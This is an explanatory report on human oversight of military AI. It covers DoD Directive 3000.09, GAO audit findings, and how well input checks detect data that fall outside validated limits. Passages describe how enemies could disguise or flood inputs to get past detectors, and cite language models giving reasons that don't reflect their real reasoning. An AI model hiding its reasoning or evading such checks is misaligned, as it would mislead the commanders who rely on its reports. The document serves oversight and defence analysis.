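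Developers have to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. If new software or further learning changes how the weapon operates, they have to test it again. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask its operator before continuing. These limits are guardrails, and the question to the operator is a gate that the weapon reaches only when it can't stay within them.

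Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The early approval is valuable because, as with Patriot, it is expensive to act on objections after the design is finished.

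The directive calls a weapon *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The table applies these definitions to four examples.

| Example | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Autonomous weapon | Before development and before fielding |
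| Supervised system that defends a base against incoming missiles | Autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt |
| Stand-alone software that recommends buildings to targeting staff | Not a weapon | None |

The exemption for defending bases would cover much of what Patriot does in automatic mode. The exemption makes sense when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, but the 2003 errors came from a system of this kind. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements.

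### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known sentence requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticized the new version for missing an opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the old one.

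The US government defended the vagueness in a 2018 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. It also distinguished judgment from control, pointing out that an operator who approves each strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little or no judgment over the use of force.

That is a good argument against treating an approval button as proof of judgment, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a particular design passes. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't list what an operator must be able to see, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon without either clearly breaking the rule.

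### Why recommendation software falls outside

The last row of the table shows the gap that concerns critics. The directive covers software that cues or prioritizes targets when it is part of a weapon. If the same function runs on a separate computer and sends its results to an analyst, a person selects the target and another system, such as a missile, attacks it. The directive then covers the missile but does not require senior approval for the software that suggested the target.

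The distinction assumes that the person between the software and the missile makes an independent choice. If they do, a mistaken recommendation is like any other bad intelligence. If they accept nearly every recommendation, the software and the missile together behave much like an autonomous weapon, although neither is formally classified as one. Hawley made a similar point about Patriot's poorly trained crews.

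A difficulty with extending the current scope to every program that informs an attack is that it would then cover maps, weather forecasts and databases. One solution would be to extend it only to software that names or ranks particular people or places as targets, which would include Maven's recommendations but not weather forecasts.

Recommendation software falls outside the directive, but other rules still apply. Commanders must obey the law of war whatever tool they use, and the department has ethical principles for AI in general. But the software isn't subject to the directive's requirement to show senior officials, before use, that it works under realistic conditions.

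### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum dates from June, so the deadline passed by the end of September.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without announcing it. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees in Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, but the committees don't have to publish what they receive. Only the text of an update would show whether it covers recommendation software or explains what "appropriate" means.

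### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has already revised another document, its joint targeting doctrine, without public notice. The doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack, so it applies to the work that Maven supports. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified but unpublished version approved in April 2026 and described it in an article that The Straits Times carried as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

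A new chapter on the future of targeting calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

Bloomberg calls this the clearest sign so far that the Pentagon wants to take people out of life-and-death decisions, but the quoted passages only describe what may become necessary and don't authorize any particular system. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them.

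Some of the proposed uses would add checks. The doctrine suggests that AI could compare data from several sources to corroborate a target. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check a target against public sites such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such a check might have flagged a school, and it would improve accuracy more than the faster route from sensor to weapon that the doctrine also promises.

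The Pentagon's strategy favors speed. In June it announced tools to "compress the time" between intelligence and options for commanders, and said they would not select or strike targets autonomously. By that description, the tools would fall outside Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon's January strategy also calls for AI models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. There is a case for removing an AI company's ban on a particular use, since the company is outside the chain of command, but the department would then have to rely more on its own limits.

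### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has taken a different route by regulating AI models as well as weapons. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy, required the Pentagon to form a team by 1 June 2026 to assess AI models. The team has until 1 June 2027 to produce a department-wide framework with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use.

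This could close part of the gap, because it would cover models that recommend targets even when they are not attached to a weapon. But assessing the model alone would miss faults elsewhere. At Minab the wrong entry was in a database, and a well-tested model could have passed it on unchanged. The assessment would also have to include the records that the model uses and the people who act on its output.

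The clearest proposal for fiscal 2027, Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that only the Senate version contained the provision in October 2026, so the final act may omit it. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered preparations for a similar command, with a target date of 1 October 2027.

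Putting tests and operations under one commander would bring testers closer to the people who use the systems. It could also weaken the tests, since that commander would be judged on how quickly new systems reach the field.

Some senators want tighter rules. Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on 21 September that agencies may have put rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance". Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that Reed has also called on Congress to set standards and "rules of the road" for military AI.

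### Britain's broader policy

The British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry's work, so it covers recommendation tools as well as weapons. Senior officers in the ministry's main organizations are responsible for applying the policy, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on their progress.

For weapons, the ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one. Under the policy, a person may supervise the system in real time or control it by setting its operating parameters in advance. The policy gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defenses may need to fire faster than a person can react.

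The scope of the British approach is better suited to recommendation systems. It is harder to tell whether the approach produces better checks, because the 2025 report comes from the officers who carry out the policy, whereas an outside auditor has examined what the equivalent US policy achieved.

### Ten projects and three staff

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the auditor that investigates federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies what it calls Responsible AI. A May 2021 memorandum set out the policy's six "tenets", or priority areas, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memorandum signals what should happen but is not a department instruction (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always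 followed, report shows*).

The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. It updated its summaries of the projects to March 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives most of the counts below.

| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
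|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Alignment of requirements with the six tenets | 4 reported none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | 9 had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | 7 had taken steps |

Any system that recognizes targets has risks in operational use, and a team that has identified some can test for them and set limits. The six projects with identified risks are therefore not necessarily more worrying than the other four. Those four may be low-risk or at an early stage, or their teams may not have looked hard enough, and the published counts don't show which.

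The answers about requirements matter because developers design and test a system against its requirements. If the requirements don't cover how the system should behave on unfamiliar inputs, it can pass every test without anyone finding out how it handles them. Monitoring matters later, when conditions have changed since the tests. Three teams didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring for such changes.

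According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told the GAO that Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force said it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models. Military targeting relies heavily on classified systems, so reviewers may lack these tools where a mistake would do the most harm.

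The GAO's ten projects can't show how common these gaps are. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. The GAO did not choose the ten at random, and it warns against generalizing from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. The answers also come from people who work on the projects, and most of the answers predate the January strategy's push for speed. They do show that the gaps exist in some projects, which is enough to justify looking at the rest.

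The findings on staffing don't depend on the sample. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and officials said it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete. A council that helps parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told the GAO that they had problems during that time that collaboration could have eased.

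The policy leaves most of the work to the services and agencies that own the 378 projects, so three people were never going to review them all themselves. Those services and agencies need expert help, and respondents told the GAO that more of it would make the guidelines easier to apply. The department agreed to address staffing and to give the council a charter, but according to NPR it had done neither by 22 October.

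### Approving each recommendation or setting limits beforehand

Hegseth has said that in military AI, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. His company fell out with the Pentagon over this. People who agree that humans should stay in charge can still disagree about when a human decision is most useful.

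The best reason to examine each consequential recommendation is that some facts don't exist until shortly before the strike. A commander who approves attacks on a type of building in January can't know who will be inside a particular one in March. The law of war also requires attackers to call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, so somebody or something must still be checking the target at that point. A person may also notice a warning sign that no rule anticipated, such as playground markings in the yard of a supposed barracks.

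Supporters of advance limits reply that this describes an ideal reviewer. An officer with 20 seconds, or one who sees only the software's summary, won't notice the play markings. Requiring approval for every recommendation may make matters worse, because the queue grows and the signature leads everyone else to assume someone has checked.

The best argument for setting limits in advance is that careful thought takes time, and commanders have more time before an operation than during it. A commander can consult lawyers, intelligence staff and specialists in civilian harm, then restrict the software to certain kinds of target in a certain area for a certain number of hours. The restriction applies equally to the first recommendation and the thousandth. Limits set in advance may be the only option for defense against fast missiles. A ship's crew can decide beforehand that its defenses may fire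 only at objects above a given speed on a course toward the ship, which would exclude most aircraft.

A limit based on categories works only if the software classifies things correctly. The database listed the school at Minab as an IRGC facility, so a rule permitting strikes on IRGC facilities would have allowed a strike on the school. The Patriot criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also set in advance, and a descending Tornado jet met them. Limits set in advance can also go out of date, as Citigroup's price control did.

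Limits set in advance work well against dangers that people can foresee and a machine can measure, such as a target being too close to a hospital or a record being too old. Human review at the time of the decision is better for facts that change or need interpretation, provided the reviewer has their own evidence.

Limits and human review also compete less than the dispute suggests, because good limits leave fewer recommendations to review. Suppose software recommends 1,000 fixed sites in a day and 20 of them are wrong. Twenty review teams working around the clock have about 29 minutes for each site. Now suppose the commander rules out any site without a recent image, which removes 600 recommendations, including 16 of the 20 errors. The same teams then have 72 minutes for each of the other 400. If they catch half of the remaining errors, two wrong targets get through, compared with ten if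 they caught half without the rule.

The rule also holds back 584 sound targets until someone obtains new images. A commander who expects those sites to launch missiles that night may find the delay unacceptable. For most buildings, the only consequence is a later strike, so fixed sites are the strongest case for requiring both an advance limit and a check shortly before the attack. Missile defense is the strongest case for relying on advance limits alone, but those limits should then be much narrower than the criteria Patriot used in 2003.

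Both arrangements depend on people knowing what the system can do. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that appropriate human judgment requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, through development, testing and training. Commanders need that knowledge to set sensible limits, and reviewers need it to recognize recommendations they should question.

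Neither side is asking for what the April doctrine calls "human monitoring." Someone who watches AI initiate actions doesn't examine each one before it happens, and may not have set the limits either. Monitoring can be a useful addition when the limits are tight and there is time to intervene. If it replaces both setting the limits beforehand and deciding on each action at the time, the monitor has the same job as a Patriot crew in automatic mode.

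## How to tell whether an input lies within validated limits

Commanders can keep a system within its operating boundaries only if someone has written them down and software or staff check each input against them. Checking a date or a speed takes simple arithmetic. It is much harder to detect that a photograph shows a kind of building new to the system. In a September 2026 benchmark of such subtle cases, every method missed more than half of the unfamiliar images when set to pass 95% of the familiar ones.

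### Recording the limits

A record of validated limits does for a recommendation system what the operational design domain does for a robotaxi. Suppose a military has software that recommends buildings as targets from satellite images. The record might look like this:

| Subject | What the testers covered |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Four satellite cameras |
| Age of image | Three bands: under 7 days, 7–30 days, 31–90 days |
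| Place | Six regions |
| Type of object | Ten types of building |
| Combinations | Number of tests and errors for each combination of the above |

The record should include location, because landscapes and buildings differ from place to place. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings from above. If developers trained it on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. The record should also list the tasks testers covered. Probasco and colleagues worry about language models marketed as all-purpose assistants, because operators will try them on tasks that nobody has tested.

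The last row is the hardest to fill. Four cameras, three age bands, six regions and ten building types make 720 combinations. If the testers ran 2,000 tests spread at random, about 45 combinations would have no test, and the rest would average about three each. An input could then have a camera, age band, region and building type that had each been tested, but never together. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced such a combination: a descending friendly jet, a transponder that did not reply and no direct link to headquarters.

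Testing every combination thoroughly is rarely practical. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, testers need 59 tests in a row without an error. Doing that for each of the 720 combinations would take about 42,500 tests. Testers can instead cover every pair of conditions, such as each building type in each region and each camera with each age band. With careful planning, about 3,500 tests can include every pair at least 59 times. These tests could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, so testers should add any larger combinations they suspect could cause errors.

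The test data can contain mistakes too. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 50,000 test images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 of them that earlier reviewers couldn't assign to any category. They found that 655 showed something outside all 1,000 categories, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that was labeled as an electric ray. Another 962 did belong to a category. The reviewers couldn't settle on a label for the remaining 980, even with image searches and an AI model's description. Some inputs therefore can't be clearly classified as inside or outside the limits.

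### Range, freshness and agreement

The simplest input check compares each value with a permitted range. A rule that prices must be positive would have rejected the −1 that Citigroup's screen used as a price when its market data were missing. Range rules work only if the sensor reports the value correctly and somebody has chosen a quantity that matters to check.

A freshness rule rejects data older than a set age. It should use the date someone last observed the site, because the date staff last opened or edited the file can be much later. At Minab, for example, a rule based on the latest review of the building could have treated an old description as recent. A freshness rule also assumes that little has changed since the observation, which is reasonable for a bridge, but a building's use can change in a day.

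Staff can also check whether independent sources agree. If two sources are each wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in one case in 400. If half of each source's errors have a shared cause, both are wrong in about one case in 40. The two Patriot reports of the same nonexistent missile may have had a shared cause. Before counting two sources as independent, staff need to trace where each one's information came from.

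### Distance from familiar data

Range rules examine one value at a time. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a whole set of values is from the average, taking account of how the values normally vary together. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measurements, μ is the list of averages in the familiar data, and Σ is a table of how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two measurements, this becomes

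D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where each z is the number of standard deviations from the average, and ρ is the correlation between the two measurements.

Take an air-defense adviser whose familiar aircraft tracks have an average speed of 200 meters per second, with a standard deviation of 40, and an average altitude of 6,000 meters, with a standard deviation of 2,000. Faster aircraft usually fly higher, with a correlation of 0.8. Two new tracks arrive:

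| Track | Speed | Altitude | z₁ | z₂ | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 260 m/s | 9,000 m | 1.5 | 1.5 | (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) ÷ 0.36 = 2.5 |
| B | 260 m/s | 3,000 m | 1.5 | −1.5 | (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) ÷ 0.36 = 22.5 |

Every value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, so a range rule would pass both tracks. But track B is fast and low, which is rare in the familiar data. If those data follow a bell curve in both dimensions, 5% of familiar tracks have a D² above 6, and about one in 77,000 is as far out as B. The check would flag B and pass A. The flag would not be evidence that B is hostile, since a friendly jet can also fly fast and low.

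For images, developers usually apply the Mahalanobis distance to numbers that a neural network computes just before it chooses a category. One network in *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) produces 1,024 such numbers for each image. The check computes the average of these numbers for each category and measures a new image's distance from the nearest average. It assumes that the numbers in each category follow a bell curve and that all categories have the same spread.

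Müller and Hein found that several strong networks violated both assumptions. In these networks, images that produced small numbers tended to pass the check, familiar or not. This helps explain why the check often failed on images that should be easy to reject, such as plain black ones. With one network, it failed 14 of 17 tests on simple artificial images. Rescaling each image's numbers to the same overall magnitude eliminated all 14 failures.

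### Disagreement among models

Developers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points, then flag inputs on which the models' predictions differ. This method assumes that the predictions will be similar for inputs like those in the training data and will differ for unfamiliar ones.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object that disagreement among models shows only how much they still have to learn about the familiar categories. With more data on those categories, the models become more alike and disagree less, even though just as many unfamiliar inputs exist. Li and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a related method that estimates the uncertainty in a single model's parameters. Adding training data on airplanes, dogs and trucks made the method worse at detecting inputs from other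 categories.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

Distance and disagreement both produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is too high. *Conformal p-values* set this threshold without assuming a bell curve:

1. Set aside some familiar cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a strangeness score, such as its Mahalanobis distance.
3. Score the new input in the same way.
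4. Calculate p = (1 + number of set-aside cases at least as strange as the new input) ÷ (1 + number of set-aside cases).

If four of 999 set-aside cases are at least as strange as the new input, the input's p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.005. A gate that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less will, on average, stop no more than 5% of familiar inputs.

The guarantee assumes that new familiar inputs come from the same source as the set-aside cases, so that shuffling them together would make no difference. It fails if the set-aside images were taken in summer and the new ones in winter. It also covers only the average false-alarm rate. If 5% of all familiar images trigger false alarms, the rate for images of hospitals could still be 40%, so testers should calculate the rate separately for each important type of image.

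The guarantee limits false alarms but not how many foreign inputs the check misses. A check that flagged 5% of inputs at random would also have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would miss 95% of the foreign ones.

### Gradual change across many inputs

Conditions can drift so slowly that no single input looks strange. Detecting this requires comparing a batch of recent inputs with the familiar data:

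shift in standard errors = (recent average − familiar average) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n)

where n is the number of recent inputs. A shift of half a standard deviation is unremarkable in one input. Over 100 inputs it amounts to five standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

An average can hide changes that cancel out, so testers can also check the distribution of conformal p-values. Among 200 familiar inputs, about 20 should have a p-value of 0.1 or less. If 40 do, something has probably changed.

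Both tests assume that the inputs are independent. Forty images from one satellite pass share the same weather and light, so they provide much less evidence than 40 taken on different days. Repeating a test also produces false alarms. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise three or four a year even when nothing has changed.

These tests work only after enough inputs have accumulated, and by then the system may have made many poor recommendations. Some changes also happen too fast for the tests to catch in time. Probasco and colleagues note that models that predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A war can change behavior at least as quickly.

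### Results on obvious and subtle cases

Researchers compare detection methods by training a model on one set of images and then testing it on a mix of familiar images and images from elsewhere. They usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, and measure the share of foreign images that also pass. They call this share the "false positive rate" because they treat "familiar" as the positive answer, but for an input check it is the rate of missed foreign inputs.

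The table shows the percentage of images missed in several sets from outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The first two columns come from Müller and Hein, who used the same network for both. The third comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who used a stronger network and reported the best of 21 methods for each set.

| Foreign images | Model's confidence (2025) | Improved distance (2025) | Best of 21 methods (2026) |
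|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Varied objects and scenes | 24.6% | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 47.4% | 26.5% | 21.2% |
| Hand-checked difficult images | 41.4% | 22.4% | 16.9% |
| Categories similar to familiar ones | 60.1% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| Look-alikes from ImageNet's own test images | – | – | 65.0% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the best methods therefore detect almost 99% of the plants and 35% of the look-alikes. The third column is somewhat optimistic, because in practice nobody can choose the best method for each kind of foreign input after seeing the results.

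Researchers often call image sets "far" if they are easy to detect and "near" if they are hard. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the standard ImageNet sets are sorted by this difficulty rather than strictly by how similar their subjects are. A good score on "far" images therefore partly reflects how the sets were sorted, and doesn't show that a check will catch everything a person would consider obviously foreign.

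Suppose a military system receives 1,000 images in a day and ten are foreign, meaning they fall outside its validated limits. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate would also stop about 50 of the familiar images. It would catch all ten foreign images if they were as distinctive as the plants, but only three or four if they closely resembled familiar ones. In either case, most of the images sent to reviewers would be false alarms.

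Naming likely look-alikes in advance makes them easier to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that compare an image with written labels. On average, the best check without extra labels missed 77.8% of the look-alikes. The average fell to 58.6% when a language model supplied about 20 close relatives of each familiar category, and to 13.8% when the correct names of the foreign objects were supplied, so the models could tell most of the images apart given the right names. The developers of a targeting system could similarly list the civilian buildings that most resemble each military type, though the list would not cover resemblances that nobody had thought of.

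A method that detects unfamiliar inputs well among everyday photographs may do poorly on other images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on three kinds of medical image and found that their ranking differed from the one on ImageNet. The best method separated familiar from foreign cells almost perfectly when the species, the cell type and the scanner had all changed. It did much worse when only the cell type had changed, because it had mostly been detecting differences between scanners. A check on satellite images could make the same mistake by flagging images from a new camera and passing an image of a barracks that had become a school.

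Harmless changes to an input make detection harder still. A useful system should accept a familiar building in snow, but *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports that all the methods it covered struggled to tolerate such changes while still rejecting foreign objects. When Li and colleagues trained a model to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of foreign images, detection improved on most of their tests, but the model's accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions.

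### Why a model's own confidence is a poor check

Many models attach a percentage to each answer, and it is tempting to treat a low percentage as a warning that the input is unfamiliar. A typical image classifier calculates the percentage by giving each category it knows a score and converting the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share for a category = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories

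Suppose a model trained to classify images only as cats or dogs is given a picture of an airplane, and it scores the image 1 for cat and 4 for dog. The softmax formula gives "dog" a share of 95%. This means that the model rated the image as more like a dog than a cat. The airplane may resemble neither, but the model has no category for other objects.

A model can be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a model to identify surgical instruments. Its confidence averaged 79% when it labeled familiar images as graspers, but 94% when it gave the same label to images from a different kind of operation, with robotic instruments it had never seen. Flagging low confidence in this case would have stopped more of the familiar images than the unfamiliar ones.

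A model can also be uncertain about a familiar input because the input is ambiguous. Li and colleagues found that models were less certain about ImageNet photographs containing several objects, although these came from the same collection as the training data. Across 14 models, confidence and similar measures missed more than 60% of foreign images on average. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 models, confidence missed 53% and their improved distance measure missed 35%.

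Larger models reduce these errors only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a separate test on the internal numbers of a very large model, using labeled examples of both familiar and foreign images. Checks used in practice lack that advantage, because nobody has examples of every foreign input in advance. Even with labeled examples, the test ranked a foreign image as more familiar than a familiar one in over 5% of pairs.

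### Language models and unfamiliar cases

The evidence on language models is thinner and mostly older. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model from 2020, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96% of the time on familiar material. Confidence-based checks failed to flag more than 95% of the inputs from one unfamiliar collection of text and more than 92% from another. One of those collections poses the same kind of question as the training data, so BART may have answered some of its inputs correctly.

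BART chose among three labels, while current language models can also output "I don't know" or a request for more information. These responses can be useful warnings, but they can be wrong in the same way as an answer. Probasco and colleagues note that language models can state falsehoods confidently and give reasons that don't reflect how they reached a conclusion. The more recent test of Claude Code's auto mode on ambiguous tasks measured whether a model detected unclear permission, not whether it detected an unfamiliar case.

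Measuring how far an input is from the training data requires knowing what those data were, which isn't always possible with companies' proprietary models. A military using such a model can still compare inputs with the cases in its own tests. That comparison is closer to what it needs, since validated limits depend on what testers have accepted.

### Inputs that an enemy has disguised

In war, an enemy may try to get past a distance check by making an input resemble the familiar data. It can hide a missile launcher under a truck's canopy, or fly a combat aircraft along a civilian route at an airliner's speed and altitude. The check would pass the input because its measurements would be ordinary, both individually and in combination.

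The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision support by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In its own observations at the front of the report, the ICRC warns that enemies will behave in deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. It adds that operators often can't detect technical attacks that cause a machine-learning system to make errors.

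Müller and Hein's experiments show that a detector can depend on something irrelevant to an image's content. When they artificially shrank a network's internal numbers for images unlike its training data, the ordinary distance check detected fewer of those images. An attacker who found a way to produce the same effect with a real image could exploit this, although the experiments did not simulate an attack. Rescaling the numbers removes this weakness, but there may be others.

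An enemy can also overload the check by sending harmless but strange inputs. If every decoy goes to a reviewer, reviewers have less time for real cases. Loosening the threshold to shorten the queue would let more disguised inputs through.

The ICRC recommends letting users compare a system's output with another source of information. If that source measures something the enemy has not disguised, the comparison is a better defense than a more sensitive distance check. For example, a truck's canopy may hide a launcher from a camera without hiding the crew's radio traffic.

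### Forecasts of what people will do

Some military software predicts what an enemy will do. In its report on military decision support, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes such predictions from those based on physical laws. Engineers can calculate where a ballistic missile will land and test the calculation against real flights. CSET says there are no accurate models of human decisions and no directly observed data on them. No amount of data can remove all the uncertainty from a question like "What will the enemy do?"

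Probasco and colleagues, who use the same framework, compare this to predicting an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. They cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models of combat had ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Scarce data are part of the difficulty. Software can collect millions of social media posts, but the relevant examples are uprisings, and there have been at most a few hundred of the kind it might try to predict.

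A forecast of an enemy's intentions may have no validated limits on record, because nobody has established a range of conditions in which such forecasts work. An intelligence report that is recent, comes from a known source and is in the usual format will pass every input check. Those checks show that the system can read the report, but not that the system's forecast is any good.

The outcome of a decision doesn't always show whether the system's answer was good. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle, so testers can score the answer. An enemy's intent is a mystery, and a plan based on a forecast of it can fail despite being the best available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

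Pfaff, who directs research at the US Army War College, proposes judging whether people and software together understand a situation well enough for a particular mission, and reassessing this in each decision cycle. This approach suits decisions that commanders can revise, such as where to send patrols. It offers less protection against a first mistake that can't be reversed, such as a strike on the wrong building.

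Some predictions about human choices can also be tested repeatedly, as physical predictions can. Analysts could score hundreds of forecasts of whether a supply convoy will leave a base within 24 hours, because the question comes up every day. They may have no such record for predicting whether a government will surrender, since that question may come up only once. Even the limits drawn from the convoy forecasts would hold only while the enemy kept to the same habits.

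Software can at least word a forecast in a way that shows how little evidence supports it. Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement such as "unrest followed in 90% of the cases with these indicators" to "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". The software should also report the number of cases. If the 90% comes from nine cases out of ten, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, even if the new case resembles the old ones.

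### What imperfect checks still catch

An input check can be worth having in war even if it misses most look-alikes, can be fooled by an enemy and can't validate a forecast of intentions, because many dangerous inputs are neither subtle nor disguised. A simple rule could have detected Citigroup's missing price, the old record at Minab and the Patriot battery's missing identification codes.

Suppose that of 100 faulty inputs, 60 are out of date or incomplete, 25 are obviously foreign and 15 are look-alikes. If simple rules catch 95% of the first group, and a statistical check catches 99% of the second and 35% of the third, together they catch 87 of the 100. These proportions are invented, and an enemy who learned how the checks worked would send more look-alikes. But records would still be stale or incomplete whatever the enemy did, and the rules that find them take few resources to run.

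This reply holds only if reviewers don't mistake a pass for a confirmation. A label reading "within validated limits" could make them less careful with the 13 faulty inputs that remain. A more accurate label would list what the software checked, for example that the image is nine days old, that it comes from a tested camera and region, and that nobody has confirmed the building's current use.

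## A worked design for a military recommendation system

An air-defense crew may have less than two minutes to act on a warning that its data are unreliable. The design below shows how a crew could work with a hypothetical adviser, software that classifies the radar tracks around a military base and recommends a response to each one but can't fire anything. The numbers in the design are illustrative, and a real unit would have to replace them with its own measurements. Numbers from real incidents appear with their sources.

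### A recent mistake the design has to catch

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, and its two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that was attacking the carrier's escorts that night.

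A person decided to fire, but the people on watch didn't know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had come on shift while the jets were returning. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew's displays showed the two jets as "unknown".

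The investigators found that other information should have shown that the jets were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to hold fire.

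The Patriot crew in 2003 could not tell that the Tornado's IFF was broken. The Gettysburg's IFF fault was aboard the ship and had appeared repeatedly, so software might have been able to warn the new watch about it. The adviser's input check therefore tests the equipment as well as the track. The Navy later found the same IFF problem "across the board", so confirmation should come from a different kind of equipment, not from a second ship's IFF.

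### One track, from radar to log

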